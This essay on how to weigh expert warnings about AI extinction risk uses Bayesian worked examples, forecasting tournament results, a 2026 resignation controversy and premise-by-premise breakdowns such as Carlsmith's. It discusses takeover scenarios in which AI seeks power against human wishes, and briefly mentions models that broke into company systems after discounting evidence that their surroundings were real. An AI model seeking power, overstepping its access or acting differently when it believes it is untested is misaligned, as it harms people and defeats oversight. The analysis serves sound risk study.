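Warning people hurts Beth, perhaps because her employer will fire her for it. She would warn them with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. Her warning raises the reader's estimate to about 21%. The difference is easier to see if each woman considers 1,000 possible dangers, 50 of which are real.

| | Anna (gains by warning) | Beth (loses by warning) |
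|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 50 real dangers | 45 | 25 |
| Warnings about the 950 imaginary ones | 570 | 95 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 7% | 21% |

Anna catches nearly all the real dangers, but she raises so many false alarms that her warning barely changes the reader's mind. A warning from Beth deserves much more attention, even though she misses half the real dangers.

Anna's bias weakens her warning without turning it into evidence of safety. Her warning would be a reason to feel safer only if she were more likely to give it when the danger was imaginary. People who hear that Anthropic profits from fear are wrong to conclude from this that the danger must be smaller than they thought. Anna's silence, however, would be very reassuring. She would stay quiet about only five of the real dangers and 380 of the imaginary ones, so the probability that the danger is real would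 fall from 5% to about 1.3%.

It is hard to say whether Hubinger is more like Anna or Beth, because nobody has shown whether extinction warnings help or hurt Anthropic with investors. He is easier to believe when he admits that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, since that is embarrassing for one of its team leaders to say. Marcus criticizes large language models constantly, so a reader learns little from another criticism and more from his admission, in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that superintelligence could come relatively soon. Peter Sandman (2017), a risk communication consultant, similarly advises people who want to persuade skeptics to find an expert who leans the other way.

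### When experts agree

Signers of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues describe as the three most cited living scientists in AI. Their signatures may not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

Goldman explains why agreement among many people may add no evidence. In his example, a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru's opinion gets no more evidence for it by hearing it from the followers, even though each of them is as reliable as he is.

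The same invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that Carol, who is just like Beth, gives the same warning. If Carol reached her view independently, the reader's estimate should rise from 21% to about 57%. If Carol simply repeats whatever Beth says, it should stay at 21%. Carol's agreement adds something only if she is more likely to agree with Beth when Beth is right than when Beth is wrong. In symbols:

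P(Carol warns | Beth warns, real) > P(Carol warns | Beth warns, not real)

Carol doesn't have to start from scratch to meet this condition. She might listen to Beth's reasons, try hard to refute them and fail.

Experts on AI fall somewhere between these extremes. Sutskever was Hinton's doctoral student, so their agreement isn't surprising, but training under Hinton is also a reason to think him competent. Paul Christiano supported the September 2026 warnings, and Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano has worked on alignment for years, so he is unlikely to be just repeating Hubinger. But people who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of alignment, so a high level of worry among alignment researchers partly reflects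 who chooses the job.

Shared belief can also discourage people from looking for mistakes. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares being a skeptic at a conference on the threats of AGI to attending a service of someone else's faith. The comparison is rude, but it is fair to ask how often people at such a conference hear a good argument against the danger.

Marcus's allies are not fully independent either. Pinker, who shares many of his doubts, supervised his doctorate. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further than Marcus in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. His agreement is stronger evidence if he reached his view through his own work than if the same few essays persuaded him. For a novice counting opinions, a broad survey such as the one by Grace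 and colleagues is better than a petition because it also includes researchers who would never have signed.

### Who rates the experts?

Credentials are also a kind of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts think is important. Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University, but neither credential is for work on human extinction.

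The software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) makes this argument against Hinton in *Fool's Expertise*. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because he expected AI to replace them within about five years. Cantrill says Hinton was wrong because, although he understood the technology, he did not know how much of a radiologist's work goes beyond interpreting images. In Cantrill's view, Hinton is again going far beyond his expertise when he predicts what AI will do to humanity.

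This is a good reason not to accept Hinton's number just because he helped invent the technology, and an equally good reason not to accept reassurance just because of who offers it. Marcus trained as a psychologist, but his claim that humans would survive a hostile superintelligence is about war, disease and engineering. Cantrill, who says he does not fear for humanity's future, is also outside his field on these subjects. Hinton at least has expertise relevant to part of the argument, such as how neural networks learn.

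Asking what others think of an expert often means having to judge those people too. Casey Newton presented Marcus as the leading voice of people who think AI is fake. Benjamin Riley (2024) replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that nearly everything about Newton's essay was wrong. A reader who consulted both about Marcus would then have to choose between them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 philosophy article, is more pessimistic than Goldman and questions whether novices reliably reach better justified judgments by trying to assess rival experts.

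### What past mistakes show

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Suppose an astronomer predicts a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only a specialist can tell whether she is right, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking at the sky. If her predictions keep coming true, people can conclude that she has some special knowledge, even if they have no idea how she makes them.

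Marcus's record on what AI can do is mixed, and he was badly wrong about mathematics. Risk proponents' records also vary. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, while *AI 2027*, whose writers include Alexander, has done well so far. By Todd's account, it is one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Dylan Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that his own mistake in 2015 taught him to take this group's wild-sounding predictions much more seriously. He is still extremely skeptical of their prediction that the economy will grow by 30% a year.

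How much an old mistake matters depends on what the person is claiming now. Marcus's mistake about mathematics is a reason to trust him less when he says that AI is a long way from some other ability. It matters much less to his claim that Yann LeCun's argument is circular, which a reader can check by reading it. It also matters less to his objection that an AI able to harm people wouldn't inevitably do so, which is mostly a matter of logic.

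Good records have limits as evidence for the same reason. The success of *AI 2027* makes its writers' next forecast about AI's abilities more credible. It adds much less credibility to the ending in which AI kills everyone, because that outcome depends on the AI's goals and how people respond.

Nobody has a track record at predicting human extinction, and p(doom) estimates are unlikely ever to provide one. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be reasonable, and as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was above 50%. If people are still here in 20 years, that won't prove either number wrong. Everyone agrees on how to check a prediction of an eclipse, but the historian Nils Gilman (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy* that society has no agreed way of deciding when someone is entitled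 to make a claim about the future.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get around this problem. If people who forecast well over a few years also tended to agree about extinction, that would be a reason to listen to them. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

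There are reasons to favor either group. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, discusses possible groupthink among experts. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on short-range questions, and nobody knows whether it carries over to technical questions about the end of the century.

The first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four AI tests, experts gave the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. One of those results was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters thought was 2.3% likely.

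The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their views on existential risk and found almost no correlation. This is a weak test, because few of the questions were about AI and the groups' scores were close together. Even so, the result doesn't support the claim that good forecasters have already shown the danger to be either tiny or large.

Discussion doesn't necessarily lead people to agree. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The worried group's figure is more than 160 times as high, although both groups consisted of careful people who had volunteered to discuss the question.

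Experts and superforecasters have since moved closer together on AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work, assuming that happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute had also asked some of the same people in 2025 and 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Experts raised their average rating by 0.20. Superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs by 0.39, which brought them closer to the experts' view.

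Company leaders still expect much more than either group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The leaders have products to sell, but this gap may not be a good reason to discount them, because the experts may have underestimated progress. The panel's median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened in 2026.

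The gap is even wider for catastrophe. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute contrasts Dario Amodei's 25% with the panel's estimate of a 2% chance that a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The institute describes Amodei's figure as the chance of human extinction, which is more specific than what he said, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from the change in wording.

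The institute now also collects forecasts from four leading AI models. Their median probability of the same kind of catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the experts' figure. One of the best models has matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, so the models' forecasts deserve some weight, though less than forecasts from four independent experts would.

### Dan Williams on responsible skepticism

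In his essay *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (22 November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams considers both the speakers and their arguments. The people he affectionately calls crazy expect AI to take over most of the work of improving AI within a few years. They think this will quickly produce superintelligence, which will then transform the world very fast, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade.

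Williams gives some weight to who these people are, because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario in 2021 for the following five years that has held up surprisingly well. Williams doesn't completely dismiss company leaders either. He contrasts them with Elizabeth Holmes, who built a company on blood tests that didn't work, whereas AI plainly does work in many fields. But he puts more weight on arguments and trends that don't depend on anyone's honesty. For example, the length of the software tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

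He remains skeptical, partly because extraordinary things rarely happen, so a claim that one is about to happen needs extraordinary evidence. By Bayes' rule, if the reader had started at 0.1% instead of 5%, even Beth's warning would have raised her estimate only to about 0.5%. Two people can therefore agree exactly on how trustworthy Hubinger is and still hold very different beliefs after hearing his warning.

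Williams calls his own position "responsible" because it accepts how fast AI is improving. He rules out confident predictions that deep learning is about to "hit a wall", a phrase that recalls the title of a 2022 essay by Marcus. He also says responsible skeptics have no conclusive arguments, so they must admit that the other side might be right and take that possibility seriously when society makes decisions. Marcus meets this second requirement better than the first, as his reply to Newton showed.

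Williams thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about how fast AI will develop and how powerful it will become, not about the direction of its development. That is a serious challenge to anyone who relies on superintelligence being far away. But the three predictions he discusses are about AI's power and its effects on the world, and none is that AI will kill people. Someone could accept all three because of Kokotajlo's record or the trends, and still think that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about what a superintelligence would want.

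## How were the extinction warnings of September 2026 received?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic, gave an extinction warning that reached millions of people overnight. In that situation, few people have time to check the reasoning behind a warning, so most rely on what they can learn about the speaker. Over the next few weeks, people argued more about Coxon's length of service, past funding and publicist than about whether he was right.

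### Seven posts and a reply

On 8 September, California time, Coxon announced his resignation in a seven-post thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. He accused both companies of racing toward a superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, and that progress was not slowing.

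In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. By his account, work continued at OpenAI because many people there had not really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon hoped American companies would agree to slow down, especially after the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

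Coxon gave no probability and did not describe how AI would kill anybody. Evan Hubinger gave a probability less than an hour and a half later, in a post that Marcus reproduces. He confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at over 10% "within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to align a superintelligence.

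Coxon was talking about the current decade, which ends in about four years, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance over the first four (1 − 0.9^0.4), and less if the danger grows as AI improves. Some retellings confused the two periods. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Hubinger correctly but summarizes his estimate as over 10% "this decade".

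Other colleagues backed Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. A week later, the first post had 169 million views (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

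The message was therefore old, and its new popularity did not make it any truer. Paddo thinks the thread spread because people still working at the labs confirmed it. That is plausible, though Lichtenberg says the public had also become more willing to listen.

### On television

Coxon appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper the next day. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reports that he did not consider present AI a threat to civilization but was frightened by how fast it was improving. When Cooper asked whether the companies' calls for regulation were lip service, Coxon said they were "begging to be regulated". He later told CBS News that the development of AI didn't look very different from "Terminator" (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026).

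Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

On 13 September Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay calling for slower development, though he did not mean that companies should stop training models. Coxon welcomed the essay as "a substantial step", according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

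Other people repeated Coxon's warning in stronger terms than he had used. TMZ presented the end-of-the-decade danger as Coxon's own belief, though he had attributed that belief to the people building AI. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial, opens by quoting him as saying "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", which omits both the word "could" and the people to whom he attributed the belief. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, considers "could" essential because it separates a possible outcome from an inevitable one. Marcus's headline also rejects a stronger claim than Coxon made, since it denies that AI is "going to" kill everyone by 2030.

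### Six weeks on the job

The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied on X that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Reports of how long Coxon had been at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. If he joined in July, as paddo reports, he had been there five to ten weeks. Marcus pointed out that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, and called it absurd to describe him as entry-level.

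Coxon's short stay at Anthropic weakens the part of the thread that describes how people there think, because someone who has been there for six weeks has heard fewer conversations than someone who has been there for years. That was a reason to want confirmation, which Hubinger and Benton provided. The short stay has almost no bearing on whether humans could control a superintelligence, because he couldn't have learned that at Anthropic however long he stayed.

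Goertzel (2026), a veteran AGI researcher, examines Coxon's earlier history in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He accepts that Coxon is sincere and technically skilled, but reports that Coxon was a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and received about $20,000 the next year from a foundation that supports effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members worry about extinction. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a "doomer" before he worked at any AI company.

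Some of this is guilt by association, particularly the reminders that the disgraced cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried belonged to the same movement. But Goertzel's main point is relevant. If a man joins an AI company unworried and leaves terrified, he probably saw something there that frightened him, but if he was already terrified when he joined, his fear is much weaker evidence about what goes on inside. He may also have befriended mostly colleagues who shared his fear, and so overestimated how common it was.

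Other critics investigated the publicity. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm was booking his interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organization. If the sources are right, people should be more careful about taking his word, which much of the thread depends on, but they have no reason to doubt Hubinger or Benton on that account.

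Torres (2026), a critic of the movements behind AI safety, writes in *AI Safety, Explained* that the publicity appeared to be a "coordinated effort". That may be right, since Paddo notes that the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, which suggests an agreed release time. But people also coordinate true warnings, as flood agencies do, so coordination would not show that this warning was false.

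Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim preposterous and says Coxon has been "huffing the fumes" at work. This is an example of what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, because it explains Coxon's belief by where he works, and that explanation would fit equally well if the belief were true. Hamiel also recommends Marcus's post as thoughtful, and Marcus begins that post by defending Coxon from attacks on his character.

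Issues & Insights dismisses the warning because earlier predictions of disaster failed, such as Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation and Jimmy Carter's fear that the world might use up its proven oil. Coxon made neither prediction, so these failures don't count against his record. They are still a reason to start with a low probability when someone predicts the end of the world. But a list of past predictions can never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

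### A marketing stunt?

Coxon had denied in advance that his warning was a "marketing stunt", but many people thought it was one. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, writes of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" and also mentions Coxon's short time at Anthropic. These points fit together badly, because a new recruit who publicly says his employer is behaving irresponsibly is an odd choice to promote a share sale.

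According to Goertzel, Coxon also gave up his first Anthropic shares by leaving two months before he would have received them. But he gained a huge audience just as he was hoping to move into communicating with the public about AI's future. The marketing charge is more plausible against Hubinger, because he still works for Anthropic, though a warning about extinction is an unlikely way to reassure its investors. There is little evidence on whether such warnings attract investment at all.

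Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, repeats the accusation of criti-hype, but he also complains that Coxon offered no evidence and hardly any detail about how extinction would happen. This second complaint is accurate about the thread, whether or not Anthropic has a commercial motive. Jones goes too far when he says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Axios reports that AI is already accelerating AI research, although that is far from a process that runs without people.

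### Did the industry invent the danger?

Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October essay for Prospect, that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate by drawing on old tales of intelligent machines and encouraging a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He suggests the industry has succeeded so well that it now believes the myth. He says the real counterargument to the warnings is about this framing and has little to do with probabilities.

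Much of this is persuasive as criticism of the news coverage. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered only, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked what the estimate was based on. Ball objects to the assumption that people who make a technology must know best what it will do to the world, and he is right that it needs defending.

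His argument does not show that the danger is unreal, because a company can exaggerate a real threat for years. His account also oversimplifies the history. His own examples of earlier warnings include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. People founded OpenAI partly because of fears like theirs, so to some extent the warnings led to the industry.

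Ball also finds it odd that a "junior researcher" set off the panic. An insider's seniority hardly matters if people should stop deferring to insiders.

### Numbers without a method

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, objects that AI researchers are assigning probabilities to something for which they have no framework. He compares this to venture capital, in which investors back ten wild business plans because one might succeed, and imagines researchers introducing themselves as "under 10%" or "over 10%" guys.

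Marshall's comparison is about Silicon Valley's manners, but his underlying objection would apply to anyone. Hubinger did not show in his post how he had reached 10%, which is a good reason to give the figure little weight but doesn't make the danger small. If nobody has a method for estimating the risk, a figure of 0.1% is no better supported, and neither is Marcus's own "maybe 3%". Marshall still warns left-leaning readers against dismissing the whole affair as a scare, because developers are rapidly building systems that often do things nobody intended.

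Marshall also mistakenly credited a warning about AI's effects on mathematics to the journalist Matteo Wong. It came from the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Wong had once interviewed. The mistake is a reason to check Marshall's other attributions, but his point about probabilities doesn't depend on this one.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks for the missing framework. He uses a standard formula for risk:

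R = H × E × V

H is the probability of a hazard, such as a flood. E, the exposure, is the value of whatever lies in its path, and V is how vulnerable those things are. For human extinction, the exposure is every human life, but Benthall complains that nobody has said precisely what the hazard is, because "AI" can mean almost anything.

When the formula is applied to extinction, H is the chance that somebody builds an AI capable of attacking humanity, and V is the chance that everyone dies if they do. Hubinger's figure is compatible with different combinations of the two. A 10% risk could mean that such an AI is unlikely to be built but would certainly kill everyone (10% × 100%), in which case the only useful precaution is not to build it. It could also mean that such an AI has an even chance of being built but probably wouldn't kill everyone (50% × 20%), in which case better defenses against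 disease and cyberattacks might save humanity.

### What Coxon was in a position to know

In the first of his two posts about the thread, Marcus called Coxon's description of the two companies plausible. In the second, he wrote that Coxon was in a position to speak about some things but others were outside his expertise, and complained that the media rarely made this distinction.

Marcus thought the most valuable part of Coxon's testimony concerned people's state of mind. After three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon could presumably report what many people there believed, though not what all of them did. Marcus treated Hubinger's post as corroboration. Coxon later told ABC News that colleagues discussed AI's biggest risks "around a couple of times a week", which is the same kind of testimony because it requires him only to listen and report honestly.

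Marcus saw much less reason to trust people at these companies about how the world works outside their technical specialties. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing how a government would respond to an attack or whether islanders would survive a plague. So a reader can accept that Coxon's colleagues are afraid and still doubt that their fear is justified.

Some statements in the thread fall between these two groups. Coxon's training qualified him to say that progress was not slowing, and the pretraining figures that OpenAI published in November support that claim. His claim that no other human activity is as dangerous depends on a comparison with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and a pretraining researcher has no special knowledge of either.

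Although Marcus disagreed with Coxon, he applied this test to him and defended him from personal attacks, which made him fairer than most of Coxon's other critics.

### Marcus on war and politics

Marcus was less careful about risk proponents as a group. He wrote that they seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works", which matters because they are imagining a war between humans and machines. The second half of this criticism is an objection to their argument, since any prediction that humanity will lose such a war has to account for supplies, repairs and human resistance, whoever makes it.

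The first half is about the people. That matters for Hubinger's number, which readers have to take on trust. But Yudkowsky and Soares published a scenario, so a critic can point to the step that would fail. Marcus has no military credentials either, and Vermeer's team at RAND, which has studied war for decades, could not rule out extinction.

Marcus also doubted that "Doomers" have "any clue what they are doing" when they try to change the real world. That doubt is relevant to whether to follow their political advice, but not to whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, since an ineffective campaigner can still be right about the danger. Their political advice should be judged by what their campaigns achieved. Within days of Marcus's post, the head of Anthropic was publicly calling for a slowdown, though a call for a slowdown falls short of an actual one.

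In the same passage, Marcus described Coxon as apparently a "card-carrying member of that party", shortly after objecting to people calling him a Democratic operative. He presumed that Coxon was relying on something like Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but admitted that Coxon had not spelled out his own. A flaw in their book would therefore count against Coxon's argument only if that presumption is correct.

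Arguments about manners continued into October. Alexander accused Steven Pinker of making personal attacks in social media posts about AI, and Pinker replied that he had mainly offered reasons. Alexander called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable" before answering those reasons one by one.

The main statements from the episode call for different kinds of evidence.

| Statement | Type | Do facts about the speaker matter? | What would test it |
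|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon: people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Testimony about beliefs | Yes: his honesty and whom he talked to | An anonymous survey of staff at several AI companies |
| Coxon: AI progress is not slowing | Claim about a trend | Very little | Results on new tests, and pretraining data |
| Hubinger: over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Forecast without a published argument | Yes, until he gives his reasons | His reasons, step by step, and his record on nearer forecasts |
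| Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence | Testimony about his employer | Yes: his position and his interests | An outside review of Anthropic's research plans |
| Critics: the warnings are fear marketing | Claim about motives | Yes, because it is about the speakers | Internal messages about why people spoke and who arranged the publicity |
| Ball: the industry imposed the story | Claim about origins | Yes for the origin, no for the danger | A history of who made the warnings and who paid to spread them |
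| Marshall: nobody has a framework for these probabilities | Objection to a method | No | A method that gives accurate probabilities for other unprecedented events |
| Marcus: nobody has properly explained how AI would kill everyone | Objection to an argument | No | The published scenarios, checked for missing steps |
| Marcus: risk proponents know nothing about war | Claim about people | Only where they ask for trust | Military specialists' assessment of their scenarios |

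## How can a reader test a contested risk claim on its content?

An anonymous survey could test Jacob Coxon's claim that people at AI companies fear for humanity, but no survey can show whether AI will kill everyone. That claim is a long argument squeezed into one sentence, and two people who disagree about it may disagree about any part of the argument. A reader who takes it apart can check some of the parts and find out which of the others matter most. The steps are the same for a warning and for a reassurance:

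1. Fix the outcome and the date. "AI could be catastrophic" might become "AI will cause the death of every human being by 2100".
2. Remove the name. Copy the claim and the reasons for it onto a page that doesn't say whose they are.
3. Write out the premises, including any that the speaker took for granted.
4. Mark each premise as checkable, a forecast or testimony.
5. Find the crux, the sub-question whose answer would do most to change someone's view.
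6. Ask what each side would accept as disproof, preferably before the evidence comes in.
7. Ask which decisions depend on the number.

An author's reputation adds nothing to an argument that the reader has fully checked, so the reader can judge it without the name. Testimony is different because its weight depends on who gives it. "Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence" is weak evidence from a stranger but much stronger evidence from Evan Hubinger, who works there. Marking the premises therefore also shows the reader which ones depend on who states them.

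### Two people and four steps

Suppose a risk proponent and a skeptic are arguing about whether a superintelligence will kill everyone by 2100. They agree on four steps that would have to happen, and each estimates the probability of every step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Proponent | Skeptic | Proponent's figure ÷ skeptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence | 80% | 80% | 1 |
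| It seeks power against human wishes | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| It succeeds | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Everyone dies | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| All four steps | 10% | 0.4% | 25 |

The proponent's total is 25 times the skeptic's, but they agree completely about whether superintelligence is coming. Their largest disagreement is about whether an AI that had already won would leave anyone alive.

If they had been arguing about whether humanity will permanently lose control of its future, they would not have needed the last step. The proponent's total would be 20% and the skeptic's 4%, a fivefold gap. Much of the original gap therefore came from the outcome they chose to discuss. The skeptic sounded dismissive at 0.4%, even though she thinks there is a 4% chance of permanent loss of control.

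The crux also depends on the outcome. If she adopted the proponent's figure for the last step and kept her others, her estimate for extinction would rise from 0.4% to 2%, more than if she gave way on any other step. For loss of control, the most important question is whether the AI would seek power, and giving way on that would raise her estimate from 4% to 10%. Two people whose real concern is loss of control don't need to settle whether islanders would survive a plague, because that affects only the estimate for extinction.

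All four steps are forecasts, so nobody can check them today, but some of the claims they rest on can be checked. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) splits a similar argument into smaller claims. One of these, which developers can test, is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 made a closely related mistake when they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

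Readers can check other premises just by thinking about them. The second step usually relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this idea, and that the leading defenses don't establish that version. A reader who agrees still shouldn't lower the probability of the second step to zero, because a badly defended premise can be true. But if the proponent cut his figure for that step from 50% to 25% because of the paper, his estimate for extinction would fall from 10% to 5%. He could make that change without forming any opinion of the paper's author.

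Kraus broke down the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in much the same way and concluded that it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The last question is easy to miss because it isn't a step in the argument, but its answer affects several steps. In the book's story, for example, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found this combination implausible in December 2025. Less than a year later, Claude helped to prove the hypothesis. By then, a British government institute was already testing leading models for dangerous hacking skills, though some companies' own tests had gone wrong.

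### Joseph Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith published a much more careful analysis of this kind, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. He asked how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from nearly all humans by 2070. The table lists his premises in simpler words. He estimated each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true.

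| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
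| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note to say that his estimate had risen to over 10%.

Faster AI progress can't explain that whole increase. If Carlsmith had become certain of the first premise and kept his other figures, the total would have been only about 8%. He must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about dangers the premises don't cover. A reader in late 2026 who regards the first two premises as settled and accepts his original figures for the rest gets just under 10%.

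Carlsmith asks readers not to take the exact figures seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warns that he mostly discusses AI risk with friends and colleagues, many of whom he knows because they worry about it.

The analysis is useful because other people can change one number without changing the rest. Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human power. He thinks people might respond to such a disaster by recalling products, changing laws or banning some systems. Someone with more faith in that response could lower the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 10%, which would reduce the total to about 1.3%. She and Carlsmith would then know that they disagreed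 about how governments and companies react to disasters, and they could check their views against historical evidence.

### Do long chains make a danger look too small?

Multiplying many probabilities tends to give a small answer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticized this way of estimating risks as the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways the method can go wrong.

People may forget to take the earlier steps into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, each of four steps toward disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, every step has a 50% chance, and someone who multiplies four of those together gets about 6%. The right answer is

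0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

All four steps would usually happen together, in the world where alignment is hard. Once the first step has happened, we are much more likely to live in that world. The probability of the second step should then rise from 50% to 82%, and few people make adjustments that large in their heads.

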